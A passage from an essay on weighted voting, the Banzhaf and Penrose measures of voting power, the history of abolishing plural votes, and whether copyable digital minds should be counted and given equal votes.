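The company could also move its minds into B just before census day and out just after it, and B would keep the extra weight for up to ten years. A residence requirement, like the waiting periods for freemen, would make this harder, but officials would have to decide where a mind lives if it runs in three states at once. Counting it where its computer is would repeat the mistake of counting prisoners where they are held.

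Leaving digital minds out of the count also has drawbacks. If they have interests of their own, they must live under laws they did not choose, as Rainsborough said of the poor, and they may need a representative's help more than most people do. If officials ignored the minds and enlarged B until it had 500,000 human voters, its member would serve 900,000 residents, while A's would serve 500,000. Ginsburg's argument for counting children and foreigners also applies to digital minds if they can bring their problems to a representative.

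But extra seats help people without votes only if the voters who elect the representatives have some reason to care about them. This is virtual representation, which works much better for some groups than others. Parents usually vote with their children in mind, and many non-citizens have relatives who can vote. By contrast, the voters who gained seats by counting enslaved people also profited from their labour. Digital minds who lived independently among human neighbours might be in a similar position to non-citizens. Minds that a company owned and put to work would be much closer to enslaved people, and counting them could reward the company for keeping them without a vote.

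A rule modelled on section 2 would remove the reward. If the law treated all the digital minds as citizens of voting age, B would lose four-fifths of its base and count as 100,000 people, so a vote there would weigh the same as one in A. B could recover its lost weight only by letting the minds vote. That incentive would be welcome if the minds were independent, but if they were copies that obeyed their maker, the maker would control four-fifths of B's votes.

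## Does a weighted vote give the power its weight suggests?

In the 1960s, boards of supervisors governed many of New York's counties. In most of them, each town or city elected one supervisor with one vote, however many people lived there. In Washington County, Kingsbury had 11,012 residents and Dresden had 426. The equal-population rule of *Reynolds v. Sims* made such boards hard to defend. To keep their towns as districts, some counties gave each supervisor votes in proportion to the town's population.

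A member with ten times the votes may have much more than ten times the chance of changing a result, or no more chance than any other member. Giving a town with ten times the people ten times the votes may therefore not give every resident an equal share of power.

### Twenty-one votes and no power

The lawyer John Banzhaf made this criticism in a 1965 article called *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*. The best-known example is Nassau County, on Long Island, which had weighted its supervisors' votes since 1917. In 1964 the town of Hempstead, where more than half the county lived, had two supervisors with 31 votes each. Oyster Bay had 28 votes, North Hempstead 21, and Long Beach and Glen Cove two each. A motion needed 58 of the 115 votes to pass.

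Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, since they had at least 59 votes between them. If only one of the three was in favour, the motion could get at most 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 = 56 votes, and it failed. The three largest members therefore always decided the result, and North Hempstead's supervisor, who cast 21 votes, could never change it.

The Banzhaf index puts a number on this. For each member, one goes through all the ways in which the other members could vote and counts those in which this member's vote decides the result. If member *i* is decisive in *d*ᵢ cases, the index is

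*β*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ / (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)

For each member of a board of six, the other five can vote in 2⁵ = 32 ways. Each of Nassau's three largest members was decisive in the 16 where the other two large members disagreed. The three smaller members were never decisive. Each large member therefore had an index of 16/48, or one third. The last column below shows the indices if each member had kept the same number of votes but the pass mark had been 63.

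| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Index, 58 to pass | Index, 63 to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (first) | 31 | 27.0% | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| Hempstead (second) | 31 | 27.0% | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| Oyster Bay | 28 | 24.3% | 33.3% | 20.4% |
| North Hempstead | 21 | 18.3% | 0% | 13.0% |
| Long Beach | 2 | 1.7% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Glen Cove | 2 | 1.7% | 0% | 5.6% |

Raising the pass mark by five votes would have given all three small members some power, because Hempstead's two supervisors, with a combined 62 votes, would have needed another member's support.

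The actual board may have been closer to this than the usual account suggests. The county charter barred any one town's supervisors from casting more than half of the board's total vote. In 1970 the state's highest court put Hempstead's share at 49.6 per cent, and a federal appeals court later quoted that passage in *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors*. Yet 62 votes out of 115 is 54 per cent, so the county presumably limited Hempstead's vote in some way that these figures don't show. If Hempstead's two supervisors could not win by themselves, the small members had some power, though not much.

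The Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community is a clearer case. When six countries formed the Community in 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12. De Raaij, Duchin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* that Luxembourg could never affect the result. Its vote would matter only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes.

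The gap between weight and power usually shrinks as an assembly grows. In 1787 Luther Martin, a delegate from Maryland, worried that the large American states would have too much power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted together. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, credit him with seeing that weight and power can differ, but calculate that the two were almost exactly proportional in his example of 13 states. Under simple majority rule, the ratio of two voters' powers generally approaches the ratio of their votes as the number of voters grows, provided none holds a large share of the votes. If everyone voted independently, Mill's lawyer with six votes would have had about six times the power of a labourer with one.

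### Power in proportion to population

In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), Chief Judge Stanley Fuld of the New York Court of Appeals adopted much of Banzhaf's argument. Washington County had proposed one vote for every 279 residents, with no supervisor casting more than 15. Kingsbury would have had three supervisors with 13 votes each, and Dresden one supervisor with two. Saratoga County had proposed a similar plan.

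Fuld held that a member's power to decide a vote had to match his town's share of the population, rather than the number of votes he cast having to match it. If one member represented 60 per cent of the people and cast 60 per cent of the votes, he would have all the power whenever a simple majority was enough. Fuld accepted that some members would influence their colleagues more than others, and considered only the power that came from the votes themselves. Because a list of weights does not show this power, he required counties to produce a computer analysis before using weighted voting. He also worried that judges might end up in a "mathematical quagmire", a phrase he took from Frankfurter's dissent in *Baker v. Carr*.

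Judge Charles Breitel dissented. He objected to making the counties prove that their plans were constitutional when nobody had shown that they were not. The alternatives also had drawbacks, because a county that wanted equal districts had to merge its small towns with larger ones or create a board too big to deliberate. Breitel would have allowed local experiments unless the imbalance was extreme.

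Nassau tried to meet the new standard. In 1972 it gave its supervisors 35, 35, 32, 23, 3 and 2 votes, with 71 needed to pass. The winning combinations were the same as those of the 1964 board with a pass mark of 63, so the last column of the table applies here too. Glen Cove had 1.8 per cent of the population and 5.6 per cent of the power. In 1973 the state's highest court upheld the plan because the largest gaps above and below a fair share added up to only 7.3 percentage points. That measure understates errors for small places, since an extra 3.8 points triples the power of a town with 1.8 per cent of the population but hardly matters to one with half.

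The county changed the weights again in 1982, to 30, 28, 22, 15, 7 and 6, with 65 votes needed to pass a measure. Long Beach, with seven votes, now had three times the power of Glen Cove, with six. Hempstead's two supervisors had 58 votes together, so they could reach 65 with Long Beach's votes but not with Glen Cove's.

### Penrose's square root

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, had worked out the main ideas in 1946, when people hoped that the new United Nations might become a world government. According to Felsenthal and Machover, later researchers largely forgot his work and reinvented much of it. Penrose asked how much power an ordinary voter has when voters elect delegates who then vote in an assembly.

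Suppose that *N* people choose between two candidates, each by tossing a fair coin, and that *N* is odd. One person's vote decides the election only if the other *N* − 1 divide equally. The chance of this is

C(*N* − 1, (*N* − 1)/2) / 2^(*N* − 1) ≈ √(2/(π*N*))

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. The approximation gives about 0.008 for 10,000 voters and 0.0008 for a million. A hundred times as many voters make each one only ten times less likely to be decisive, because the winner's typical lead grows with the square root of the number of voters.

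To decide what the assembly does, a voter must decide who the delegate is, and the delegate must then decide the assembly's vote. If a town has 10,000 voters and a city has a million, their voters have equal power when

0.008 × (power of the town's delegate) = 0.0008 × (power of the city's delegate)

The city's delegate therefore needs ten times the power of the town's, although the city has a hundred times as many people. This is Penrose's square-root rule, which makes each delegate's power proportional to the square root of the number of voters the delegate represents. In an assembly large enough for power to be proportional to voting weight, the weights should follow the same rule.

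The equal-population rule would instead give the city a hundred times as much representation as the town. If the city's votes were always cast together, each city voter would then have ten times a town voter's power by Penrose's calculation. But if the city's delegate had only ten votes to the town's one, a city resident would have a tenth of a town resident's share of representation, a wider gap than the one between Georgia's congressional districts in *Wesberry v. Sanders*. The two approaches conflict when places of unequal size are kept whole, as the New York counties wanted, but not when the city is split into a hundred districts of 10,000 voters, each with its own independent member.

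The *Iannucci* standard also differed from Penrose's rule, because it made a supervisor's power proportional to population rather than to the square root of population. By Penrose's reasoning, it favoured residents of large towns.

### Why federal courts distrusted the index

New York City relied on a square-root calculation before the US Supreme Court in *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989). The Board of Estimate controlled zoning and city contracts and shared control of the budget. The presidents of the five boroughs had one vote each, although Brooklyn had 2,230,936 people and Staten Island had 352,151. The mayor and two other citywide officials had two votes each, except that the mayor could not vote on the budget.

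The usual measure, also used in *Evenwel*, gave a gap of 132.9 per cent for the boroughs alone, or 78 per cent counting the citywide officials as well. The city's lawyers used the Banzhaf index and divided each member's power by the square root of the population represented, which reduced the gap to 30.8 per cent. Brooklyn had more than six times Staten Island's population, but the square root of that ratio is only about 2.5.

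The Court rejected the city's method. Justice Byron White wrote that the index was theoretical and ignored party, race and voting habits. He also thought that people are "shortchanged" if they elect one representative while an equally large district elects two, whatever their chance of deciding an election. White admitted that counting people might secure fair representation imperfectly, but he did not think the index did better, because it ignored how the board worked from day to day. Justice Harry Blackmun added that even 30.8 per cent was too much, so the city would probably have lost under its own method.

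Four years later, in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993), Judge Arthur Spatt of the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York struck down Nassau's 1982 weights. Hempstead had 55.9 per cent of the population and 58 of the 108 votes. It would have won every vote under an ordinary majority of 55, but the pass mark was 65, so the representatives of most of the county's people could not pass anything by themselves. Spatt thought the system "completely incomprehensible to most citizens" and recommended equal districts. The county replaced the board with a legislature elected from districts.

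His point about Hempstead is hard to answer. If Hempstead's supervisors voted together, under any weights they would either decide everything or be unable to pass anything by themselves. Some of his arithmetic is less persuasive. He found a deviation of 156 per cent by dividing the population by the number of supervisors, without considering their weighted votes. A county with unequal towns would fail that test however well its weights worked.

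The decision did not end weighted voting. In *Roxbury Taxpayers v. Delaware County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1995), the US District Court for the Northern District of New York refused to read *Morris* and *Jackson* as banning it altogether. Sixteen New York counties still use weighted votes. *Ontario County Weighted Voting* (Bezila, Mukherjee and Bishop, 2022) reports that consultants for one of them tested about a thousand combinations against the Banzhaf index before the county adopted new weights.

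Matching the index to population can produce strange weights when a motion needs more than a simple majority. De Raaij and colleagues calculated weights for Ontario County's 21 supervisors at a pass mark of three-quarters. The town of Victor had 14.1 per cent of the people but needed 26.5 per cent of the votes for its index to match, enough for its supervisor to block a motion alone. The index assumes that each member is as likely to vote no as yes, so at three-quarters it measures power by results that would hardly ever happen. De Raaij and colleagues propose assuming instead that members vote yes with a probability equal to the pass mark, which keeps the weights much closer to population.

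### Voters are not coins

If a million people voted by tossing coins, each side would finish within a tenth of a percentage point of half the vote in about 95 per cent of elections. Real elections are rarely that close. Voters share parties, newspapers and economic troubles, so their choices move together. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-tossing model against American and European election results and rejected it. They found that the chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of voters, so it falls much faster than Penrose's 1/√*N*.

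This largely removes the case for square-root weights. If voters in the city are a hundred times less likely than voters in the town to decide who represents them, their delegate needs a hundred times as much power to compensate. Power in proportion to population, as *Iannucci* required, is then about right.

Defenders of the index reply that it measures the power the rules give people before anyone knows how they will vote. Penrose admitted that random voting did not match the usual facts, but argued that nobody can easily predict what a representative will decide. This reasoning suits a constitution meant to outlast today's parties, but it gives less support for assuming that a million strangers will choose independently. Banzhaf's simplest criticism requires no assumption about how people vote, because under the 1964 weights and a pass mark of 58, North Hempstead could not have changed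 any result however the others voted.

Members of the assembly may also not vote independently of each other. The plaintiffs in *Jackson* said that Hempstead's two supervisors voted together most, if not all, of the time, and Banzhaf objected that the town's power was not the sum of theirs. If the two always agreed, the 1982 board in effect had one member with 58 votes, who could block every motion and needed the support of only one of Oyster Bay, North Hempstead and Long Beach to pass one. Hempstead's index would then have been 70 per cent, against the county's figure of 53.85 per cent, and Glen Cove's would have been zero.

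Penrose studied the same effect in large electorates and called a group that always votes together a "resolute" bloc. If a million other people vote by tossing coins, a bloc of 2,000, with 0.2 per cent of the votes, will get its way about 98 per cent of the time. A bloc that small would usually matter much less in a real election, because the other voters would seldom divide so evenly.

Copies of a digital mind that always voted alike would form such a bloc, even if each had only one vote. Their formal weights would understate their power, as the county's figures did for Hempstead.

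## Why did equal voting win politically?

People with extra votes usually had enough power to defend them, so it is surprising that nearly all of them lost those votes. Most research on the history of voting is about why governments gave the vote to people who had none, which is a slightly different question. A government could do that and still limit the new voters' influence by giving other people more voting power, and several did so for decades.

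| Place | Most men could vote | Unequal weights abolished | What ended them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 1849 | 1918 | Military defeat and revolution |
| Britain | 1884 | 1948 | A new majority in Parliament |
| Belgium | 1893 | 1919 | A postwar settlement, after years of strikes |
| Sweden | 1909 | 1918 | Fear of revolution |
| US state legislatures | 1850s (white men) | From 1964 | The Supreme Court |

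In Sweden, a Conservative government let nearly all men vote for one house of parliament but kept plural voting for the other. One person could still have up to 40 votes in the local elections that indirectly determined that house's members.

Even an equal vote may change little at first. In 1912 Italy tripled its electorate without changing its electoral districts. Larcinese's *Enfranchisement and Representation* finds that left-wing reformers won a larger share of the votes after the reform but no more seats, and that the aristocracy kept its place in parliament.

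### The vote as a promise

When most people are poor, giving them the vote lets them tax the rich. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich still extended the vote to prevent revolutions, because no other promise they could make would have been credible.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, poor people can threaten a revolution only in certain years. The rich can offer them money in those years, but everyone knows that the payments will stop when the danger passes. If one year in ten is dangerous and the rich pay £10 a head in each dangerous year, the payments average £1 a year. If a revolution would be worth £5 a year to poor people, those payments will not prevent it. Giving them the vote will, because they could then set taxes themselves and have £10 every year.

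A strong workers' movement can therefore make the vote less likely. If workers could revolt in any year, the rich have to keep paying them, so their promise to do so is believable and they can prevent a revolt without sharing power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state before it got democracy.

They also point out that giving the vote to only some of the poor works as a promise only if poor voters become the majority. The same reasoning applies to weighted votes, although they do not make that argument. Belgium gave every man a vote in 1893, but the men with two or three votes could still outvote the rest, and the socialists kept calling general strikes.

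### The Swing riots and the election of 1831

When Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced parliamentary reform in 1831, he said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Farm labourers had been rioting across the English countryside since August 1830, in the Swing riots. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the riots won support for reform. They mapped 2,818 riots, counted those within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies, and compared these counts with the seats won in 1831 by Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform.

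Each nearby riot raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier results and local conditions. The reformers' average share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831, and Aidt and Franck calculate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 per cent. They call this about half of the increase, but by these figures it is nearer two-fifths.

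The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them, which suggests that they did not break out mainly in places already turning towards reform. Because the riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, Aidt and Franck also used the walking time from Sevenoaks to predict where riots would occur. Using this method, and another that matched similar constituencies, they estimated effects two to five times as large. The range is wide, so we can be more confident that the riots helped the reformers than about how much they helped.

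The rioters gained nothing from the 1832 Reform Act, because farm labourers could not vote before or after it. So the Act was not a promise to them of the kind that Acemoglu and Robinson describe. It looks more like an attempt to win over the middle class before that class sided with the poor.

In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) also studied how members of Parliament voted in March 1831, when the bill passed by one vote. Peaceful campaigning influenced them, and they were more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence, but violence in the countryside did not. The Swing riots seem to have frightened voters and patrons more than they frightened sitting members.

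### Conquered or granted?

In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski (2009) studied data on voting rights worldwide since the first representative institutions, excluding countries such as the United States where the rules varied by region. Using strikes, riots and demonstrations as signs of a revolutionary threat, he concluded that poorer men had mostly won the vote by threatening revolution. Women, by contrast, gained the vote when parties hoped to benefit from granting it.

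Unrest and reform can also coincide because people protest when they think reform is within reach. In *Workers of the world, unite!*, Aidt and Jensen tried to avoid this problem by using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which would alarm a government but were not caused by its own reform debates. They too found that the threat of revolution made wider voting rights more likely in Europe between 1820 and 1938.

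These studies make it hard to believe that rulers gave poor men the vote out of principle alone. But we would expect the same results if frightened rulers simply gave way. There is much less support for the more distinctive claim that rulers respond to occasional threats by extending the vote but to constant threats only with money. Przeworski doubts the German example because Germany introduced a broad male vote for its national parliament at unification. He also cites the economic historian Peter Lindert, who found that Bismarck's social insurance redistributed very little.

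### Paying for drains

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, explain why an elite might want more voters even if nobody threatened it. A politician with £1,000 to give away can offer £10 each to 100 voters. If there are 10,000 voters, he can offer only two shillings each, and he will probably win more votes by building a sewer. In a small electorate, politicians spend public money on favours for the few voters who might change sides. The other members of the elite pay for these favours and get none, so if they are the majority, they can gain by enlarging the electorate.

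British towns badly needed sewers. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29 in the 1830s, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase went on drains, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief, however, fell from 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century, which counts against Acemoglu and Robinson's view that the rich were promising money to the poor. Taxes did rise later, from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, so their theory fits the later reforms better than that of 1832.

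The spending came after the reforms, so neither set of figures shows what the reformers wanted. In *Democratizing from Within*, Basu, Boix and colleagues (2022) think that better public services resulted from the new voters' demands and were not the reason for enfranchising them. Lizzeri and Persico do not deny that fear of revolution played a part, and say only that their model works without it. Their reasoning also counts against very unequal weights, because a politician could buy the votes of Gatton's seven electors for far less than those of a city.

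### Parties looking for voters

In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives, who had just helped to defeat a Liberal reform bill, passed one of their own that gave the vote to more people. Acemoglu and Robinson think Disraeli expected reform to come anyway and wanted to control its details. They doubt the usual explanation, that he hoped grateful new voters would support his party, because the Act increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs but by only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong. If that was his aim, he miscalculated, because the Conservatives lost the next election.

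Basu and colleagues have better evidence that party mattered. They used 300 parliamentary votes between 1830 and 1918 to estimate what share of men each member would have enfranchised. From the 1840s to the 1910s, the average Liberal favoured a share more than 50 percentage points higher than a comparable Conservative. Whatever their party, members from very unequal constituencies favoured a share 10 to 20 points lower than members from very equal ones. Perhaps this was because their existing supporters had more to lose if poorer men gained the vote.

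Party advantage also explains much of how women gained the vote. Teele (2020) finds in *Women & the Vote* that 44 per cent of the countries where women can vote extended the vote to them gradually, after some men already had it. In those countries, politicians who faced serious competition tended to support the change if they expected women to vote for their party. In another 28 per cent, a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage.

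This explanation fits the end of plural voting in Britain much better than the threat of revolution does. Liberals and then Labour attacked second votes that mostly went to their opponents. By 1948 nobody in power seriously feared an uprising over them.

### Soldiers and defeated governments

Prussia, Sweden and Belgium abolished weighted voting within about a year of the end of the First World War. A natural explanation is that governments could no longer conscript men and then tell them their votes should count for less. Rainsborough had made a similar argument at Putney for soldiers who had fought for Parliament. Basu and colleagues find that the war apparently persuaded reluctant British Conservatives to accept a vote for every man.

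But Sweden stayed neutral, so it had no returning army to reward. Przeworski found that the size of a country's armed forces made no difference in any of his analyses, even when he allowed for governments extending the vote shortly before they mobilised. Defeat probably mattered more in Prussia, where it brought down the monarchy. In Sweden, the revolutions in Russia and Germany alarmed conservatives. Shared sacrifice is a more plausible explanation for Britain and Belgium, which were on the winning side.

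### Why one vote each?

Fear, self-interest and war may explain why countries abandoned the old vote weights, but not why reformers chose exactly one vote each instead of a fairer scale. A possible reason is that people can dispute any scale of unequal votes. In Belgium, a shopkeeper could reasonably ask why a diploma brought two extra votes and a house only one. Nobody in Sweden could have shown that the right maximum was 40 votes rather than 30. Each party also has a reason to propose the scale that suits its own supporters, and its opponents will recognize this.

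Equality avoids this because there is only one way to make votes equal. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a solution a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because it stands out. When he asked people to divide $100 into two piles and try to match a stranger's division, nearly all chose $50 and $50. Rival parties might similarly settle on equal votes without agreeing about why votes should be equal.

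This is largely conjecture. Nobody seems to have tested whether disputes over the scale brought down weighted systems, and some lasted a very long time. The forty-shilling rule survived for four centuries, perhaps because a number can stand out just by being old. Equality is also not a stable bargain among selfish groups. If three groups of the same size have one vote per person, any two could agree to double their own votes and leave the third's unchanged. Few countries have restored weights after abolishing them, which fits the conjecture, but a new majority would also be unlikely to vote away its own power. Simplicity probably explains what people choose after an old scale collapses better than it explains why the scale collapsed.

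### Breaking the lock

People who benefit from unequal voting weights can usually keep them as long as the weights decide who governs. By 1948, second votes made up less than 1 per cent of the total in Britain, too few to decide who governed, so an ordinary parliamentary majority could remove them. Elsewhere the pressure came from outside parliament, through revolution in Prussia, strikes and war in Belgium, and street protests in Northern Ireland.

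In the United States, state legislators owed their seats to the districts being challenged, and their constituents had both money and influence at stake. The Supreme Court could act because its justices did not depend on those districts for their seats.

### What equal districts did to public money

Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s found little change in how much states spent after the Court required equal districts. *Equal Votes, Equal Money* (Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder, 2000) argues that they should have studied where the money went. It compares the legislative seats per person that about 3,000 counties had in 1960 with the state money their local governments received before and after districts were equalized.

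Counties that gained representation also gained money, in 47 of the 48 states that they studied. Once they had allowed for changes in poverty, income and turnout, they found that

money per person ∝ (seats per person)^0.17

The paper reports a funding increase of almost 20 per cent for a county whose representation doubled, but its formula gives about 12 per cent, since 2^0.17 ≈ 1.12. Judges imposed the new districts on every state, so it is unlikely that counties gained seats and money only because they were already becoming more powerful.

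Ansolabehere and colleagues estimate that equal districts shifted about $7 billion a year towards the counties that had been under-represented. In 1999 prices, the most under-represented counties gained roughly $87 per person a year, and the most over-represented lost $268. The total is uncertain because the calculation assumes that overall spending did not change, yet the estimated gains add up to $7.1 billion and the estimated losses to only $4.4 billion. The study covers only transfers to local governments, which were about a fifth of state revenue, and nobody could trace where most of the rest went.

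Equalizing district populations had no clear effect on total transfers. Mostly Democratic cities and mostly Republican suburbs had both had too few seats, so the balance between the parties barely changed. *The Last Shall Be Last*, a later study of six states, found that unequal representation had affected spending in individual districts too. It also found that districts with more immigrants received less money, a gap that equal populations alone would not correct.

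### Where votes still count unequally

Equal voting has won much more completely within districts than between them. In *Distorted Democracies*, Beramendi, Boix and colleagues (2022) measured malapportionment in 65 democracies as the proportion of seats that would have to move for each district's share of seats to match its share of the population. The average was 6 per cent for lower houses and 26 per cent for the upper houses of 13 countries.

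Contrary to common belief, unequal districts do not always help conservatives. In almost half of these legislatures, the over-represented districts leaned left, as in rural Mexico and Peru. The effect was also often small. In more than half of the lower-house elections, malapportionment explained only about a tenth of the difference between voters' economic views and those of the members they elected.

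Many democracies avoid the worst inequalities because they have no upper house. The Pew Research Center (2025) counted 107 democracies, of which 62 had a single chamber. Only 24 of the 45 upper houses were directly elected. Moran (2022), in *Engineered Majorities*, compared 49 upper houses and found that 36 per cent of US Senate seats would have to move between states to match population. A majority of Americans live in nine states, which have 18 per cent of the senators. In Indonesia, a majority of the people can have as little as 12 per cent of the seats in the upper house. Colombia and Uruguay elect their senates from a single national district, so every vote has the same weight.

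Courts do not always force a change. On 11 November 2026, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the upper-house election of July 2025 was held in an "unconstitutional state", as Nippon.com's *Japan Top Court Rules 2025 Election in Unconstitutional State* (2026) reported. A vote in one district had counted for up to 3.13 times as much as a vote in another. This was the first such ruling on an upper-house election since 2014, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), but the court refused to annul the result. The elected members kept their seats, and parliament still has to correct the unequal map.

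Some of the remaining inequality was a concession made to secure agreement. Moran notes that extra seats can help a country adopt democracy by reassuring small regions or minorities whose consent it needs. But the extra seats can remain after that need has passed. The US Constitution protects its concession more strongly than most, because no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent.

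## Do the moral arguments for equal votes hold when voters can be copied?

Equal voting came about through riots, party rivalry, war and court orders, none of which shows that it is just. Philosophers have offered better reasons for it, but nearly all of them were writing about people who could not be copied.

We can test most of these reasons with one case. A town has 200 voters. One of them, Ada, is a digital mind who makes 100 copies of herself. Each copy starts with her memories and opinions, and can reason and suffer as she can. The copies then live separate lives, with different jobs and friends, and after a few years they disagree with Ada and with each other about many things. They never merge, so Schwitzgebel's dilemma about beings that divide and recombine does not arise. Should each copy have a vote, and do the other 199 voters have any grounds for complaint?

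### Being seen as an equal

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that a society should advance everyone's interests equally, and that people must be able to see that it does. People disagree about what equal treatment requires, and their judgement leans towards their own interests and experience. If a few people decide for the rest, the rest have good reason to suspect that their interests counted for less, even if the rulers are kind. An equal say is a form of equality that people can recognise even when they disagree about what else equal treatment requires.

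Jeremy Waldron points out in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree in good faith about justice but still need a single law. He argues that majority voting respects them because it gives each person's view the greatest weight possible while giving everyone else's view equal weight.

Both arguments favour giving each of Ada's copies a vote. After a few years, she no longer knows their interests well enough to speak for them, and they have opinions she does not share. If all 101 had to share one vote, the law would publicly treat each one's judgement as worth about a hundredth of a neighbour's.

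Waldron's argument looks weaker on the copies' first day, when 101 voters hold the same opinions and only Ada has thought them through. But electoral law does not discount the vote of a man who got all his political opinions from his father. Christiano's argument applies from the start, because each copy has her own life to lose.

The other residents do lose something, because each one's share of the vote falls from 1/200 to 1/300. But births and immigration also reduce each resident's share, and having an equal say doesn't guarantee anyone a fixed share.

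Rawls's account of citizenship gives a reason against giving some copies less say because they turned out slightly less able. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar explain that he treated the capacities that make someone a citizen as a "range property", like being inside a circle. All points inside a circle are equally inside it, however near the edge they are, and everyone who has the capacities to the required minimum has the same standing.

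### No superiors

Niko Kolodny doubts that a vote gives people much control over their own lives, since one vote in a large electorate almost never changes the result. In *Rule Over None* (2014), he justifies democracy by people's claim not to be anyone's social inferior. He argues that because a state enforces its decisions, has final authority and is hard to leave, people with more say over those decisions are socially superior to people with less. Equal opportunity to influence the decisions prevents this inequality.

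On this view, a law that denied Ada's copies a vote would place them below everybody else in town, including Ada. It would also weaken the state's claim to their obedience. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, observes that no existing state has authority over all its subjects on every issue. He suggests that a law's democratic origin may give the state authority in some cases where it would otherwise have none. Copies without a vote would lack that reason to obey, as Rainsborough said at Putney about the poor.

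Kolodny's argument counts against Ada if she keeps control of her copies. If they vote as she tells them, she in effect casts 101 of the 300 votes and needs only 50 of the other 199 for a majority. Her copies are then her inferiors, and in political matters her neighbours nearly are too. Blackstone wanted to take the vote away from people under another's control, but Kolodny's reasoning suggests ending the control and letting the copies keep their votes. Ending it may be impossible if Ada has built obedience into their characters.

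Suppose instead that she gives no orders. She could still afford to make 100 voters who were likely to agree with her, at least for a while, and most of her neighbours could not. If political equality means equal opportunity for influence, this is an inequality, even though every vote has the same weight. Many philosophers define it that way. Wodak, in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, objects that this definition should not be an orthodoxy, and notes that philosophers have written far less about political equality than about material equality. Copying gives them a practical reason to settle the definition, since making these voters would not violate a rule that only compares the weight of votes.

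The copies might also keep agreeing without anyone controlling them. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that defenders of majority rule overlook the power that comes from numbers. Members of a persistent minority have the same vote as everyone else but reliably fewer allies. He concludes that majoritarianism conflicts with political equality, and that institutions that can restrain a majority, such as federalism, need not be undemocratic. If he is right, residents whom a bloc of copies always outvoted would have a complaint about equality even though no individual ruled them. The argument also protects copies. In Ada's town they have only 101 of the 300 votes, so the other residents could outvote them every time.

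### Terms that nobody could reasonably refuse

Charles Beitz thought philosophers had been too quick to infer equal procedures from equal respect. In *Political Equality* (1989), he calls the terms of political participation fair if no citizen could reasonably refuse them, given interests that all citizens share. These include interests in being publicly recognized as an equal, in not having one's needs unjustly neglected, and in well-informed public debate. Andrei Marmor argues more directly for a similar conclusion in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*. He holds that fairness is part of what makes political authority legitimate, and that fairness requires an equal distribution of political power.

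Ada's copies could reasonably refuse terms that gave them no vote, because such terms would mark them as inferior and leave politicians free to ignore them. The other residents could reasonably refuse terms that let anyone with enough hardware add voters without limit. Both complaints can count under Beitz's test, so fair terms might give every existing copy a vote but restrict who may make more. This gives the test an advantage over arguments that derive the vote directly from a person's status, which offer little guidance on how many people somebody may create.

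The test is harder to apply to minds less like ours than Ada's. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think humans understand little about what an artificial person could reasonably reject. They also note that Rawls thought people needed to agree on fair terms partly because no one could dominate the others. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think this may not hold for a person who can split into many and live indefinitely. Such a person could cooperate on fair terms but might not need to.

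### Everyone affected, or everyone bound

Other philosophers begin with the decision and ask who should share in making it. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects, while the all-subjected principle gives one to everyone bound by the resulting law. If a country dams a river, people downstream in another country are affected by the decision but not bound by the country's laws. Robert Goodin has argued that the all-affected principle, taken seriously, would give everyone in the world a say in every decision, because almost anybody might be affected by something that voters might decide.

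In *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?*, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg (2022) argue that both principles need an addition. AI software has interests in the thin sense that it has goals a law can frustrate. A virus has interests in that sense too, but nobody would give it a vote. They therefore think a voter must be a "political patient", with interests that matter politically for their own sake, which they connect with conscious experience. They think a voter must also be a "political agent", able to act or judge politically. A machine might meet only one of these conditions, for example if it could suffer but not judge, or could judge but had no interests of its own.

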